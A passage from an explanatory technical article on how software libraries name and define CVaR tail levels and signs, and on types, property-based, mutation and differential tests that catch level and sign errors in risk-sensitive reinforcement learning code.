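When the error is rare, false alarms matter as much as missed errors. *ReproRepo* (2026), which tests AI agents on reproducibility problems, measures false positives on 150 issues that developers have already patched. Two of the models it tested had false-positive rates of 2.1% and 2.8%. Suppose an audit screens 1,000 papers, 20 of which have a convention error, with a tool that finds 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 2.5% of the sound papers. It would flag 12 real errors and about 25 false ones.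 Without a person to check each flag, the audit would report an error rate of 3.7% when the true rate is 2%.

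## Parameter names, defaults and types in software

Most programmers encounter the tail level as an argument to a library function, and its name and default value may be all they see of its definition. Current libraries use different names and defaults, much as papers do.

GAMSPy, a Python package for building optimisation models, calls its tail-level argument `tail`. *Risk Aversion (CVaR)* defines it as the worst fraction of costs that CVaR averages, so `tail=0.25` covers the costliest quarter of cases. After a run, the program prints the setting by name next to the result. In the worked example, the lower bound on the objective is 112.30 for average cost and 916.67 for CVaR at 0.25. A CVaR bound close to 112 would suggest that the tail covered almost all cases.

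In the finance package fynance, the `cvar` function takes the tail probability as `alpha`, with a default of 0.05, and reports losses as positive numbers. Its example has eleven prices, which give ten price changes. At `alpha=0.2`, the result is the average loss over the worst two changes, 11.8%. Someone who wants the worst fifth but enters 0.8 gets the average loss over the worst eight, 2.5%, which looks just as plausible.

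### Nine libraries compared

Portfolio libraries differ on whether the level argument is a confidence level or a significance level. In PyPortfolioOpt's *Source code for pypfopt.efficient_frontier.efficient_cvar*, the default is `beta=0.95`, a confidence level. skfolio also defaults to `beta=0.95` and calls it a confidence level, but its documentation defines the tail as the worst "(1-beta)%" of observations, which, read literally, is 0.05% rather than 5%. Cajas (2020), who develops Riskfolio-Lib, uses `alpha=0.05` and calls it a significance level. In R, PerformanceAnalytics' *ETL* help page gives the default as `p=0.95` but includes an example that treats 0.01 as equivalent to 0.99.

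More general optimisation tools also differ. BoTorch, Meta's library for choosing which experiment to run next, maximises rewards and averages the lowest ones. CVXPY, a language for stating convex optimisation problems, averages the largest values, so its input must be costs. SDDP.jl, a Julia package for decisions made in stages, defines the level as a tail mass and uses a separate flag to record whether the problem is a minimisation (*Add a risk measure*).

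| Library | Argument and default | Value for the worst 5% | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMSPy | `tail`, no default shown | 0.05 | Costs | Cost to minimise |
| fynance | `alpha=0.05` | 0.05 | Prices | Positive loss |
| PyPortfolioOpt | `beta=0.95` | 0.95 | Returns | Positive loss |
| Riskfolio-Lib | `alpha=0.05` | 0.05 | Returns | Positive loss |
| skfolio | `beta=0.95` | 0.95 | Returns | Sign not stated |
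| PerformanceAnalytics | `p=0.95` | 0.95 or 0.05 | Returns | Negative by default |
| BoTorch | `alpha`, required | 0.95 | Rewards | Reward to maximise |
| CVXPY | `beta`, required | 0.95 | Costs | Cost to minimise |
| SDDP.jl | `β`, required | 0.05 | Costs, or rewards with the flag changed | Adjusted probabilities |

A parameter's name does not reliably show whether it is the tail mass or one minus the tail mass. fPortfolio's *portfolio-pfolioRisk* (2023) calls 0.05 a confidence level, and Cobre's *Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR)* uses the same term for a number that makes the assessment more pessimistic as it gets smaller. "Probability level" is also used both ways. It means one minus the tail mass in MathWorks' *setProbabilityLevel*, which documents a MATLAB function, and the tail mass itself in gamma-opt's *Conditional value-at-risk*, the manual for a Julia package. Perfana's *Portfolio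 CVaR* acknowledges that the level should mathematically be at the other extreme, but sets the default to 0.95 "to ease the practitioner".

The permitted range can also mislead. BoTorch accepts values above 0 and up to 1. In papers, that range usually means the parameter is a tail mass, but in BoTorch a value of 1 gives the single worst outcome. Its code also averages one more outcome than the level implies. With twenty equally likely outcomes and `alpha=0.95`, it averages the lowest two instead of only the lowest, so the delivery robot's fast route scores −40 instead of −60. The difference shrinks as the number of samples grows.

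A name such as `worst_fraction` would be hard to misread because it describes what the number measures. OPES's *risk measures* is nearly as clear with `confidence=0.95`, although other libraries use "confidence" for 0.05. A maintainer who switches conventions should also rename the parameter. If Riskfolio-Lib kept the name `alpha` but changed its meaning to a confidence level, every existing call with 0.05 would still run, but it would treat the worst 95% of outcomes as the tail instead of the worst 5%, understating the risk. With a new name, old calls that spell out `alpha=0.05` would raise an error.

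### Following 0.95 from one library to another

Suppose the twenty rewards of the robot's fast route are instead a fund's monthly returns in per cent. An analyst must put all the money in either the fund or a deposit that earns 4% every month.

In PyPortfolioOpt, `beta=0.95` selects the worst month in twenty. The fund's CVaR is a 60% loss, and the deposit's is −4%, which means a gain. The program chooses the deposit because its risk is lower.

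The analyst then moves the project to Riskfolio-Lib and copies the 0.95 into `alpha`. The function that computes CVaR from past returns sorts the twenty months and averages the lowest nineteen. The fund's risk is now −4.37%, which is lower than the deposit's −4%, so a program that minimises this figure buys the fund. The function does not check the range of `alpha` and gives no warning. The negative sign means that the "worst" months average a gain, which hints at the error, but the deposit's correct figure is negative too.

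Copying in the other direction is safer because it triggers a warning, which copying from PyPortfolioOpt to Riskfolio-Lib does not. If the analyst enters Riskfolio-Lib's 0.05 in PyPortfolioOpt, the program warns that `beta` is "the confidence-level, not the quantile".

Copying the argument's name along with its value causes a different error. Riskfolio-Lib's *Source code for Portfolio* also has a `beta`, but it sets the tail of gains, while `alpha` sets the tail of losses. An analyst who copies `beta=0.90` to protect against the worst 10% would leave the loss tail at its default of 5%.

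A third convention is to give the tail level as a percentage. In okama's *get_cvar_historic*, the default `level=1` means the worst 1%. A 0.95 copied from code that uses confidence levels would select the worst 0.95% instead of the intended 5%, and a 95 would select the worst 95%.

### Weights, entropic parameters and signs

Libraries that agree on the tail level can still define the weight on CVaR in opposite ways. GAMSPy's `weight` is the share of the objective that goes to CVaR, while `lambda` in SDDP.jl's similar blend is the share that goes to the average. The SDDP.jl manual uses four possible costs, 5, 4, 6 and 2, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 3.9 and the worst quarter averages 6, so a weight of 0.9 gives 5.79 under GAMSPy's definition and 4.11 under SDDP.jl's. mpi-sppy's *Risk Management (CVaR)* avoids this ambiguity by giving the average and CVaR separate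 weights.

Entropic parameters have the same problem. In SDDP.jl, a larger `γ` means more caution. Riskfolio-Lib's entropic function takes an argument called `z`, but its documentation describes a "risk aversion parameter" called `theta` that does not exist in the code. For normal returns, the penalty on variance is σ²/(2z), so raising `z` makes the ranking less cautious. In the earlier choice between a sure 6 and a gamble with mean 7 and variance 100, the penalty is 5 at `z=10`, so the sure option ranks higher, but at `z=100` the penalty falls to 0.5 and the gamble ranks higher. The function also adds a constant that depends on `alpha`, but it is the same for both options.

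The PerformanceAnalytics manual explains that academics expect a positive risk figure and practitioners a negative one. The package has an `invert` switch, on by default, that makes the figure negative. However, the source code in *R/ES.R* (Peterson and Boudt, 2020) applies the switch only when it computes a single risk figure. If the user also asks for each asset's contribution, the portfolio's figure comes back positive. With the default setting, an optimiser that minimises the output would therefore reduce losses when contributions are requested and increase them when they are not.

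The same code replaces the result with a missing value if an asset's worst outcomes still average a gain, because it treats this "inverse risk" as unreliable. The 4% deposit would therefore have no score.

SDDP.jl and mpi-sppy leave less room for sign errors because they use the direction of optimisation to determine which tail is bad. In SDDP.jl's example with four costs, the worst half averages 5.4. If the same numbers were rewards and the user changed the direction flag but kept the tail level, the worst half would average 2.4. mpi-sppy's *risk management.rst* describes a similar switch to the low tail when the program maximises.

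CVXPY catches some sign errors because it accepts only problems that follow its convexity rules. The average of the largest values is a convex function, so CVXPY lets users minimise it but not maximise it. A programmer who passes in rewards and tries to maximise their CVaR therefore gets an error. This is the risk-seeking mistake that picks Lottery in the four-option example. CVXPY does allow the programmer to minimise the same expression, which picks Dud. It also cannot detect a level error, because the function is convex at both 0.05 and 0.95.

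### Range checks

The simplest defence is to question unusual values. PyPortfolioOpt warns when `beta` is 0.2 or less, which catches tail masses such as 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 but not 0.25, the level in GAMSPy's example. MathWorks accepts any value from 0 to 1 but advises users to stay between 0.9 and 0.99 in most cases.

A range check that accepts any value from 0 to 1 is almost useless for catching misread tail levels. Hochreiter's *R/alpha.R* checks only that `alpha` lies in this range, although the package's examples use 0.1 for what they call 90% CVaR. If a user enters 95, the code shows the message "Invalid alpha chosen, switching back to 95%" and sets `alpha` to 0.05, which is probably what the user wanted. But it accepts 0.95 without a warning and computes CVaR over the worst 95% of outcomes.

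Rejecting every tail mass above 0.5 would catch any level error where the intended tail mass is below 0.5, but it would also block users who want only a little caution. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, ran WCSAC, a method that limits the CVaR of costs, at a risk level of 0.9. They describe this setting as "almost risk-neutral" and report that it gave the best reward and cost in their robot task. A strict limit would have blocked this experiment. A better rule is to reject values above 0.5 unless the caller adds a second argument, such as `allow_near_neutral=True`, which also records that the choice was deliberate.

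Some programs instead infer the parameter's meaning from its value. iTOUGH2, which fits models of underground flow, accepts either a risk between 0.001 and 0.2 or a confidence level between 0.8 and 0.999 (*Manual Page for Command >>> ALPHA*, 2019). The two ranges don't overlap, so the program can distinguish them. A mistake would do limited harm because the number affects statistical tests and error bands but not the fitted model.

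Guessing which convention a user meant is riskier when near-neutral settings are legitimate. If a program converted every level above 0.5 to one minus itself, WCSAC's 0.9 would become 0.1, one of the more cautious settings in use. In a sweep from 0.01 to 1, like the one in Tang and colleagues' driving experiments, caution would fall until 0.5 and then rise again. A program can also apply its guess in only some places. PerformanceAnalytics treats 0.01 and 0.99 alike when it computes the estimate, but passes 1 − `p` unconverted to the routine for standard errors. A user who enters 0.01 would get an estimate for the worst 1% with a standard error for the worst 99%.

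### Separate types for separate meanings

A type tells a programming language what kind of thing a value is. To Python, a tail mass of 0.05 and a confidence level of 0.05 are both floating-point numbers, so it accepts either one anywhere. A programmer can define a separate type for each:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class TailMass:
    share: float      # 0.05 means the worst 5%

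    def __post_init__(self):
        if not 0 < self.share <= 1:
            raise ValueError("tail mass must be in (0, 1]")

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Confidence:
    level: float      # 0.95 means the worst 5%

    def __post_init__(self):
        if not 0 <= self.level < 1:
            raise ValueError("confidence must be in [0, 1)")
```

A `TailMass` stores its number as `share`, and a `Confidence` stores its number as `level`. Python does not enforce type annotations when a program runs, but code that reads `share` will fail if it receives a `Confidence` or a plain number. A separate type checker can find most such mistakes before the program runs.

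Rewards and costs get the same treatment, and the only route from one type to another is a function whose name states the conversion:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Reward:
    gain: float

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Cost:
    loss: float

def confidence_to_tail(c: Confidence) -> TailMass:
    return TailMass(round(1 - c.level, 12))

def reward_to_cost(r: Reward) -> Cost:
    return Cost(-r.gain)
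```

Leaving 1 − 0.95 unrounded can change the VaR, because a computer stores 0.95 inexactly and evaluates the difference as 0.05000000000000004. Riskfolio-Lib's VaR function multiplies the level by the number of outcomes and rounds up. With twenty outcomes, a level of 0.05 selects the worst one, but the unrounded difference selects the second worst. The fund's VaR then drops from 60% to 20%, while its CVaR stays at 60%.

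The risk function accepts only costs and a tail mass:

```python
def cvar(costs: list[Cost], *, tail: TailMass) -> Cost:
    losses = sorted((c.loss for c in costs), reverse=True)
    n = tail.share * len(losses)
    whole = int(n)
    total = sum(losses[:whole])
    if whole < len(losses):
        total += (n - whole) * losses[whole]
    return Cost(total / n)
```

If the tail ends partway through an outcome, the function counts only the part of that outcome inside the tail. The asterisk makes `tail` a keyword-only argument, so the caller has to write its name. The function returns a `Cost`, so the next function receives a value whose type marks lower as better.

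Finally, the optimiser requires a direction and has no default for it:

```python
def choose(options, *, score, direction):
    scored = [(score(option), option) for option in options]
    if direction == "minimise":
        return min(scored, key=lambda pair: pair[0].loss)[1]
    if direction == "maximise":
        return max(scored, key=lambda pair: pair[0].gain)[1]
    raise ValueError("direction must be minimise or maximise")
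```

The program reads `loss` when minimising and `gain` when maximising. Only a `Cost` has `loss` and only a `Reward` has `gain`, so the program stops if the direction the caller states doesn't match the type.

With the fast route's outcomes stored as costs in `fast`, the code responds to common mistakes as follows:

| What the programmer writes | What happens |
|---|---|
| `cvar(fast, tail=0.95)` | Stops, because a bare number has no `share` |
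| `cvar(fast, tail=Confidence(0.95))` | Stops, because a confidence level has no `share` |
| `cvar(fast, TailMass(0.05))` | Stops, because the caller must name `tail` |
| A list of `Reward` values in place of `fast` | Stops, because a reward has no `loss` |
| `direction="maximise"` with CVaR as the score | Stops, because a cost has no `gain` |
| `cvar(fast, tail=TailMass(0.95))` | Runs and returns a cost of −4.37 |
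| `Cost(x)` for a reward `x`, without the minus sign | Runs and averages the best rewards |

Teams can use these types without rewriting the libraries they depend on. A short adapter for each library converts a `TailMass` to the number that library uses. For a 5% tail, that is 0.95 in PyPortfolioOpt and 0.05 in Riskfolio-Lib. This keeps each library's conversion in one place, where a reviewer can check it against the manual.

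### What types miss

The last two rows of the table show the main weakness of types. A programmer has to choose the type for the original number, and the computer cannot check whether that choice matches the number's intended meaning. If a paper says "α = 0.95" and the programmer misreads it as a tail mass, `TailMass(0.95)` preserves the error. The type still helps a little, because a reviewer may find "tail mass 0.95" odd where "alpha 0.95" would have looked normal. Types also cannot prevent a fault inside `cvar`, such as sorting in the wrong order, which only tests of behaviour can find.

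The meaning of a risk parameter is often lost in configuration files. A line such as `risk_level: 0.95` holds only a number, so the code that loads it has to determine which type to create. Naming the setting `tail_mass` or `worst_fraction` lets the person who writes the file specify the type instead. The loader should also reject unrecognised names, because otherwise it may ignore a misspelt `tail_mas: 0.05` and use the default.

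Large numeric arrays cause a different problem. Training code handles thousands or millions of costs at once, and giving each one its own `Cost` object would make the program much slower. A programmer can label the whole array instead, but most numerical functions take and return plain arrays, so the label is lost after the first calculation unless someone restores it. In practice, the types guard against errors when values pass between components, while the calculations inside each component use unlabelled numbers.

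Without a count of level and sign errors, we can't measure whether types reduce them, and the known cases allow only a rough judgement. Types could catch the missing inverse in Tang and colleagues' formula if it were written in code. The height of the bell curve depends on a position along the curve, but the formula supplies a probability, so a program that treated positions and probabilities as separate types would not run. It is less clear whether types would have caught OpenAI's reversed reward. They would have helped if the code passed a cost where it needed a reward, but not if somebody typed an extra minus sign in front of a reward, because the result would still count as a reward.

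### Units of measure and formal definitions

Some languages, including F#, let programmers attach units to numbers and reject code that adds metres to seconds. If AXA Rosenberg's code had treated percentages and decimals as different units, this kind of check could have rejected code that combined them. Unit checking would not catch an ordinary level error, because neither a tail mass nor a confidence level has a unit.

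A programmer can get around this by inventing a unit for each. If `c` carries the unit "confidence", the expression `1.0 - c` no longer compiles, because the 1.0 has no unit, and the programmer has to write an explicit conversion. Sign errors are harder to catch this way, because negating an amount does not change its unit. A loss of £10 and a gain of £10 are both in pounds. Even with invented units for rewards and costs, a negated reward would still have the reward unit.

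Proof assistants such as Lean go further and check every step of a mathematical argument against exact definitions. A proof assistant would have rejected the flawed proof in *RACER*, forcing the researchers to discover that their formula averaged the best returns.

The definition still needs a human check, since a proof assistant will accept correct theorems about the wrong tail. Proving a few simple facts about the definition can help catch this error. For a reward with the level as a tail mass, CVaR should equal the plain average at level 1, should never exceed the average, and should be 1 at level 0.05 when the rewards are the equally likely whole numbers from 1 to 20. A formula that averages the best outcomes fails the second and third checks, and one that uses the level as a confidence level fails the first and third.

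## Tests that expose a wrong risk attitude

Tests can catch wrong numbers and faulty functions that type checks miss. The fastest tests check one function in under a second, while the slowest trains the whole system and examines its choices.

In the examples, `tail_mean(rewards, q)` returns the average of the worst fraction $q$ of a list of rewards, and an optimiser maximises the result. In formulas, $f_q(X)$ is the same function applied to a list $X$. If the function returns losses as positive numbers instead, the expected answers change sign.

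### Known answers

Take the five rewards −10, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which average 1. The worst fifth is the single outcome −10. The worst 30% is one and a half outcomes, so the function should count half of the 1:

$$f_{0.2}(X) = -10, \qquad f_{0.3}(X) = \frac{-10 + 0.5 \times 1}{1.5} = -6.33$$

```python
from math import isclose
from statistics import mean

X = [-10, 1, 2, 4, 8]

def test_known_answers():
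    assert isclose(tail_mean(X, 0.2), -10)
    assert isclose(tail_mean(X, 0.3), -9.5 / 1.5)
```

The list is deliberately asymmetric so that each common fault gives a different answer. At $q = 0.2$, a level error gives −0.75, averaging the best fifth gives 8, and flipping the sign of the output gives 10. A function that averages one outcome too many, as BoTorch's does, gives −4.5.

The second line checks how the function rounds. Rounding down to one outcome gives −10, and rounding up to two gives −4.5. Rounding is sometimes deliberate. Tetteh and Fleming average the largest $\alpha N$ of $N$ predicted cost quantiles, with $\alpha N$ rounded up. With 32 quantiles and a tail mass of 0.1, the tail would hold four quantiles, or 12.5% of them.

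The expected answers must come from a hand calculation. If a programmer copies them from the function's output, any error in that output becomes the expected answer.

This test also cannot see the number that the rest of the program passes in. If the function is correct but the configuration file holds 0.95 where it should hold 0.05, the test passes. A second known answer, which reads the level from the real configuration, closes this gap for a system meant to guard against its worst 5%:

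```python
def test_configured_level():
    q = load_config("production.yaml").tail_mass
    assert isclose(tail_mean(range(1, 21), q), 1)
```

The worst 5% of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 is the single value 1, so the test expects the function to return 1. If the file has 0.95 instead of 0.05, the function returns 10, the average of 1 through 19, and the test fails.

### Limits

At a tail mass of 1 the tail is the whole distribution, and near 0 it shrinks to the worst outcome:

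$$f_1(X) = \mathrm{mean}(X), \qquad \lim_{q \to 0} f_q(X) = \min(X)$$

```python
def test_limits():
    assert isclose(tail_mean(X, 1), mean(X))
    assert isclose(tail_mean(X, 1e-6), min(X))
```

The same check works on a printed formula because it doesn't require working out an answer by hand. It would have exposed the missing inverse in the paper by Tang and colleagues, whose formula fails at both ends. The variant that Yoo and colleagues print fails at level 1, where the penalty should be zero but is 0.28 standard deviations.

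Both lines of the test are necessary. A function that averages the best outcomes passes the first, because the best 100% and the worst 100% are the same outcomes, but it fails the second by returning 8. The test misses faults that have no effect at either end of the range of $q$, such as using $q^2$ in place of $q$.

### Order

For rewards, the average of the worst outcomes cannot exceed the overall average, and it cannot fall as the tail widens:

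$$f_q(X) \le \mathrm{mean}(X), \qquad f_{q_1}(X) \le f_{q_2}(X) \ \text{ for } q_1 < q_2$$

These rules hold for every list, so a program can check them on thousands of random lists and look for one where the code breaks a rule. This is called property-based testing.

```python
import random

def test_order():
    rng = random.Random(0)
    for _ in range(1000):
        centre = rng.uniform(-100, 100)
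        xs = [centre + rng.uniform(-10, 10) for _ in range(20)]
        assert tail_mean(xs, 0.05) <= mean(xs)
        assert tail_mean(xs, 0.05) <= tail_mean(xs, 0.25)
```

A level error passes the first rule because the average of the worst 95% of outcomes is also below the mean. It fails the second because the function averages the worst 95% when asked for 0.05 and the worst 75% when asked for 0.25, so its result falls as the requested level rises.

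The random `centre` helps catch a function that negates its input by mistake. On a list centred on 0, such a function returns about −9, which is below the mean, and both rules hold. On a list centred on −50, it returns about 41, and the first rule fails. A generator that always centred its lists on 0 would almost never catch this fault.

### Shift

Adding 1 to every reward should move the result up by exactly 1:

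$$f_q(X + 1) = f_q(X) + 1$$

```python
def test_shift():
    moved = [x + 1 for x in X]
    assert isclose(tail_mean(moved, 0.2), tail_mean(X, 0.2) + 1)
```

If 1 is added to every reward, a function that returns an outcome should move up by 1, and one that returns a positive loss should move down by 1. This is a metamorphic test, which compares the outputs for two related inputs, so it works even if nobody knows the right output for either. It helps when a library's manual doesn't state the sign convention, because the direction of the move shows whether the function returns an outcome or a loss.

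The shift test catches a negated input or a negated output. It cannot catch a level error or an average over the wrong tail, because adding 1 to every outcome raises the average of any fixed share of them by 1.

### Why axiom tests are not enough

The shift rule is one of the coherence axioms from Artzner and colleagues. For rewards, the other three require that improving some outcomes never lowers the score, that doubling every outcome doubles the score, and that a combined position never scores below the sum of its two parts' scores. These axioms are tempting as tests because textbooks list them and they need no precomputed answers.

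CVaR satisfies all four coherence axioms at every tail mass from just above 0 up to 1. A function that misreads 0.05 as 0.95 therefore passes tests of these axioms, because it still computes a valid CVaR, but at the wrong level. The plain average, which is CVaR at tail mass 1, also passes, so a system with no caution could pass every axiom test.

The combination axiom catches a tail-side error. Suppose two bets each lose 10 in one of two equally likely situations, but not in the same one. At $q = 0.5$, averaging the worst half gives each bet a score of −10. The pair loses exactly 10 in either situation, so it also scores −10, which is better than the sum of −20 and satisfies the axiom. If the function averages the best half instead, each bet scores 0 but the pair still scores −10, which is worse than the sum and violates the axiom.

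### Test data that hides faults

Programmers often test statistical code on simulated standard normal data, which is symmetric about zero. On such data, the average of the best outcomes equals minus the average of the worst. For example, with the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 at $q = 0.2$, a function meant to report the average of the worst outcomes as a positive loss should return 2. A function that wrongly averages the best rewards also returns 2, so it passes the test.

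Standard normal data at level 0.5 is about the worst choice for a test. The correct answer is −0.80, but a function with a level error or a negated input also returns −0.80. Of the single faults in the function, this test would catch only a negated output.

### Behaviour

The last test in order of cost runs the full system on the four options Safe, Crash, Lottery and Dud and looks at which one it learns to take. With $A$ as the set of options, the expected result is

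$$\arg\max_{a \in A} f_{0.05}(R_a) = \text{Safe}$$

```python
def play(option, rng):
    rare = rng.random() < 0.05
    return {"safe": 3,
            "crash": -50 if rare else 10,
            "lottery": 30 if rare else 0,
            "dud": -60}[option]

def test_behaviour():
    picks = [train(play, config="production.yaml", seed=s)
             for s in range(10)]
    assert picks.count("safe") >= 9
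```

Here `train` stands for the team's own training program. The code changes the earlier example only by lowering Safe's reward from 6 to 3. After a level error, Crash scores 6.84, only 0.84 above Safe's old reward. Crash's outcomes vary so much that it would take roughly 1,100 draws for that gap to exceed two standard errors. With fewer draws, a system with the error might pick Safe by luck and pass the test. Lowering Safe's reward to 3 widens the gap to 3.84, so about 50 draws are enough.

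The change also widens the range of levels the test covers. The worst-$q$ average of Crash is $10 - 3/q$, which exceeds 3 only when $q$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. For any intended tail mass below 3/7, a correct system picks Safe and a system with a level error picks Crash.

The test can also flag a correct system. If a training run never draws the −50, the system should prefer Crash, so each run needs well over 59 draws, the number that gives a 95% chance of drawing the −50 at least once.

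By the same arithmetic, the test is insensitive to the exact level, so a system working at 0.4 picks Safe just as one working at 0.05 does. Tang and colleagues' printed formula would also pass. Crash has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 13.1, and at α = 0.05 the formula subtracts 0.77 standard deviations, leaving −3. A system using it would still pick Safe, although the penalty is little more than a third of the correct one. The limit test catches this error and takes almost no effort.

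### Seven faults against six tests

The table shows each test's results for a correct program, in the first row, and for programs with a deliberately inserted fault. The function tests use the five rewards with $q = 0.2$. The two order rules have separate columns, and the second compares $q = 0.2$ with $q = 0.4$.

| Fault | Known answer | Limits (q = 1, q near 0) | At most the mean of 1 | Rises with q | Shift | Behaviour |
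|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 1, −10 | −10 | −10 to −4.5 | +1 | Safe |
| $q$ replaced by $1-q$ in the function | Caught: −0.75 | Caught: crash, 1 | Missed: −0.75 | Caught: −0.75 to −2.33 | Missed: +1 | Caught: Crash |
| $q$ replaced by $1-q$ in the configuration | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught: Crash |
| Input negated | Caught: −8 | Caught: −1, −8 | Missed: −8 | Missed: −8 to −6 | Caught: −1 | Caught: Dud |
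| Output negated | Caught: 10 | Caught: −1, 10 | Caught: 10 | Caught: 10 to 4.5 | Caught: −1 | Caught: Dud |
| Input and output negated | Caught: 8 | Caught: 1, 8 | Caught: 8 | Caught: 8 to 6 | Missed: +1 | Caught: Lottery |
| Maximise replaced by minimise | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught: Dud |
| Output negated and maximise replaced by minimise | Caught: 10 | Caught: −1, 10 | Caught: 10 | Caught: 10 to 4.5 | Caught: −1 | Missed: Safe |

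Negating both the input and the output is the same as averaging the best outcomes, which is the tail-side error. In the limit column, "crash" means the program stops because the function divides by $1 - q$, which is 0.

No single test catches all seven faults, but the known-answer test and the behaviour test together do. The known-answer test checks only the function, so it misses faults in the configuration and the optimiser. The behaviour test catches those, but because it checks only the final choice, it misses two faults that cancel each other out.

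The "missed" entry in the fourth column for a negated input depends on the data. If every reward is 20 lower, the faulty function returns 12 while the mean is −19, so the test catches the error.

### Inserting faults into reinforcement learning programs

The table is a small example of mutation testing, which measures how well a set of tests catches faults. A tool makes many copies of a program ("mutants"), each with one deliberate fault, and counts how many the tests detect, or "kill". A mutant that survives points to a missing test.

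The method works well on the code of learning algorithms. In *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023) wrote property-based tests for a large class of agents, using an executable specification to supply the correct answers. For 75% of the agents they studied, the tests killed 90% of the mutants. Generic tests, which are written once and reused for every task, killed almost half of all the mutants. Tests for a risk function can be reused in the same way.

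Trained agents are harder to test because even two correct training runs differ. Thomas and colleagues trained ten normal agents and ten faulty ones from the same random seeds, then compared each pair's successes and failures with a statistical test. They counted a fault as detected if at least half of the pairs differed significantly. Detection depended heavily on the starting conditions used for testing. In a parking task with one algorithm, tests from easy starting conditions detected 20% of faulty agents on average, while tests from conditions chosen to provoke failure detected 95%. For a simulated humanoid robot trained with the same algorithm, the rates were 0% from easy conditions and 17% from conditions chosen to provoke failure.

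None of the 15 kinds of fault that Thomas and colleagues propose flips the sign of a reward or changes a risk level. Adding these two would be simple, but the scoring would also have to change, because it discards any pair in which the faulty agent fails less often than the normal one. A level error can make an agent fail less often by ordinary measures of success, since a less cautious agent finishes more tasks.

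An earlier tool can also miss an error in the risk level. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, inserted 11 kinds of fault, trained 20 agents for each, and compared several rules for deciding whether a fault had been detected, or "killed". The simplest rule required the faulty agent's average reward to be below 90% of the normal agent's in at least 80% of pairs. It caught an incorrect loss function in every combination of task and algorithm, but often missed milder faults such as noisy rewards. Comparing the full sets of rewards caught some of these. A reversed objective would probably be as easy to catch as the incorrect loss function, but a level error that raises the average reward could never trigger the 90% rule. To detect it, the tool would have to compare the average of each agent's worst episodes.

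Repeated unit tests offer a guarantee that these comparisons lack. In *ProbTest*, Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025) present a tool that calculates how many times to repeat a test of a program that behaves randomly. They inserted eight bugs into a data structure that arranges itself partly by coin tosses, and ran 26 tests, some of them metamorphic. With between 11 and 767 repeats, the tool found every bug with a probability of at least 0.95. They also tested trained agents, including one that had to avoid a cliff. It fell in about 0.7% of runs, above the 0.1% allowed, and 2,995 repeats exposed this violation in all 100 trials.

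The tool suits chance constraints better than CVaR because it does not measure how bad a violation is. It also stops at the first violation, so it rejects some systems that meet their requirement. For example, an agent that falls in 0.5% of runs meets a 1% limit but would fail a 299-run test about 78% of the time.

### Checks during training

Long training runs can go wrong in ways that earlier tests didn't cover, so some tools monitor the run itself. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one called TrainCheck. It records what happens inside working training programs, such as official tutorials, and looks for rules that always held, such as that one step must change the model's weights. It also finds the conditions under which each rule applies, then checks the rules while a new program trains.

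Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault's first effect. Monitors of loss, accuracy and similar curves detected two. One error had affected the language model BLOOM-176B, where copies of the same weights drifted apart on different processors for ten days while the loss looked normal. TrainCheck learned the relevant rule from a small run on two processors. When it had five or six example programs to learn from, fewer than 2% of its checks raised false alarms.

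TrainCheck would probably miss a convention error. A tail level is usually an ordinary Python number, which the tool does not track. One of the two errors it missed was a wrong count of training steps, stored as such a number. The tool also records large arrays only as hashes, which show whether two arrays are equal but not whether their values are positive or negative. It learns its rules from example programs, and few of those are likely to contain a risk measure.

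*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms (2023)* proposes monitors for how well and how quickly an agent learns. An agent with a reversed or missing risk penalty may learn the wrong objective well and quickly, so these monitors would not expose the error either.

A purpose-built check is short. Many CVaR methods give a positive weight only to the episodes in the tail and zero to the rest. The share of episodes with a positive weight should therefore be close to $q$, and their average reward should be no higher than that of the whole batch:

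```python
def check_batch(rewards, weights, q):
    used = [r for r, w in zip(rewards, weights) if w > 0]
    assert abs(len(used) / len(rewards) - q) < 0.02
    assert mean(used) <= mean(rewards)
```

With $q = 0.05$ and a batch of 1,000 episodes, a correct program uses about 50 episodes. A level error inside the training code makes it use about 950, which fails the first check. A tail-side error fails the second. The value of `q` should come from the written requirement, because a wrong number in the configuration would otherwise reach both the program and its check. Programs that estimate the tail's threshold gradually may need a warm-up period before the check starts. Neither check shows whether the update then makes the selected episodes more or less likely, so both miss a reversed direction of optimisation.

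### Comparison with an independent implementation

Another way to test a function is to write it twice and compare the answers, which programmers call differential testing. The second version should use a different method. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, converted to rewards, needs no sorting:

$$f_q(X) = \max_u \left\{ u - \frac{1}{q}\,E\big[\max(u - X,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

```python
def tail_mean_2(rewards, q):
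    return max(u - mean(max(u - r, 0) for r in rewards) / q
               for u in rewards)

def test_agreement():
    for q in (0.05, 0.2, 0.3, 0.95):
        assert isclose(tail_mean(X, q), tail_mean_2(X, q))
```

The two versions give the same values on the five rewards, for example −10 at $q = 0.2$. A mistake in one of them, such as sorting in the wrong order or dividing by $1-q$, makes the values differ.

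Comparison also works inside large training programs. *TTrace* compares the intermediate values of a training run spread over many processors with those of a trusted reference program. The two never match exactly because of rounding, so the tool uses a mathematical bound to work out how large a harmless difference can be.

Comparing trained agents gives much weaker evidence than comparing their risk functions directly. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested five public versions of one standard training algorithm on 56 video games. Three versions beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. The researchers traced the gaps mainly to differences in the code. When they repeated a published study with a different version of its algorithm, two of the three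 outcomes they tested reversed. So if two trained agents differ in how cautious they are, a misread risk level is only one of many possible causes.

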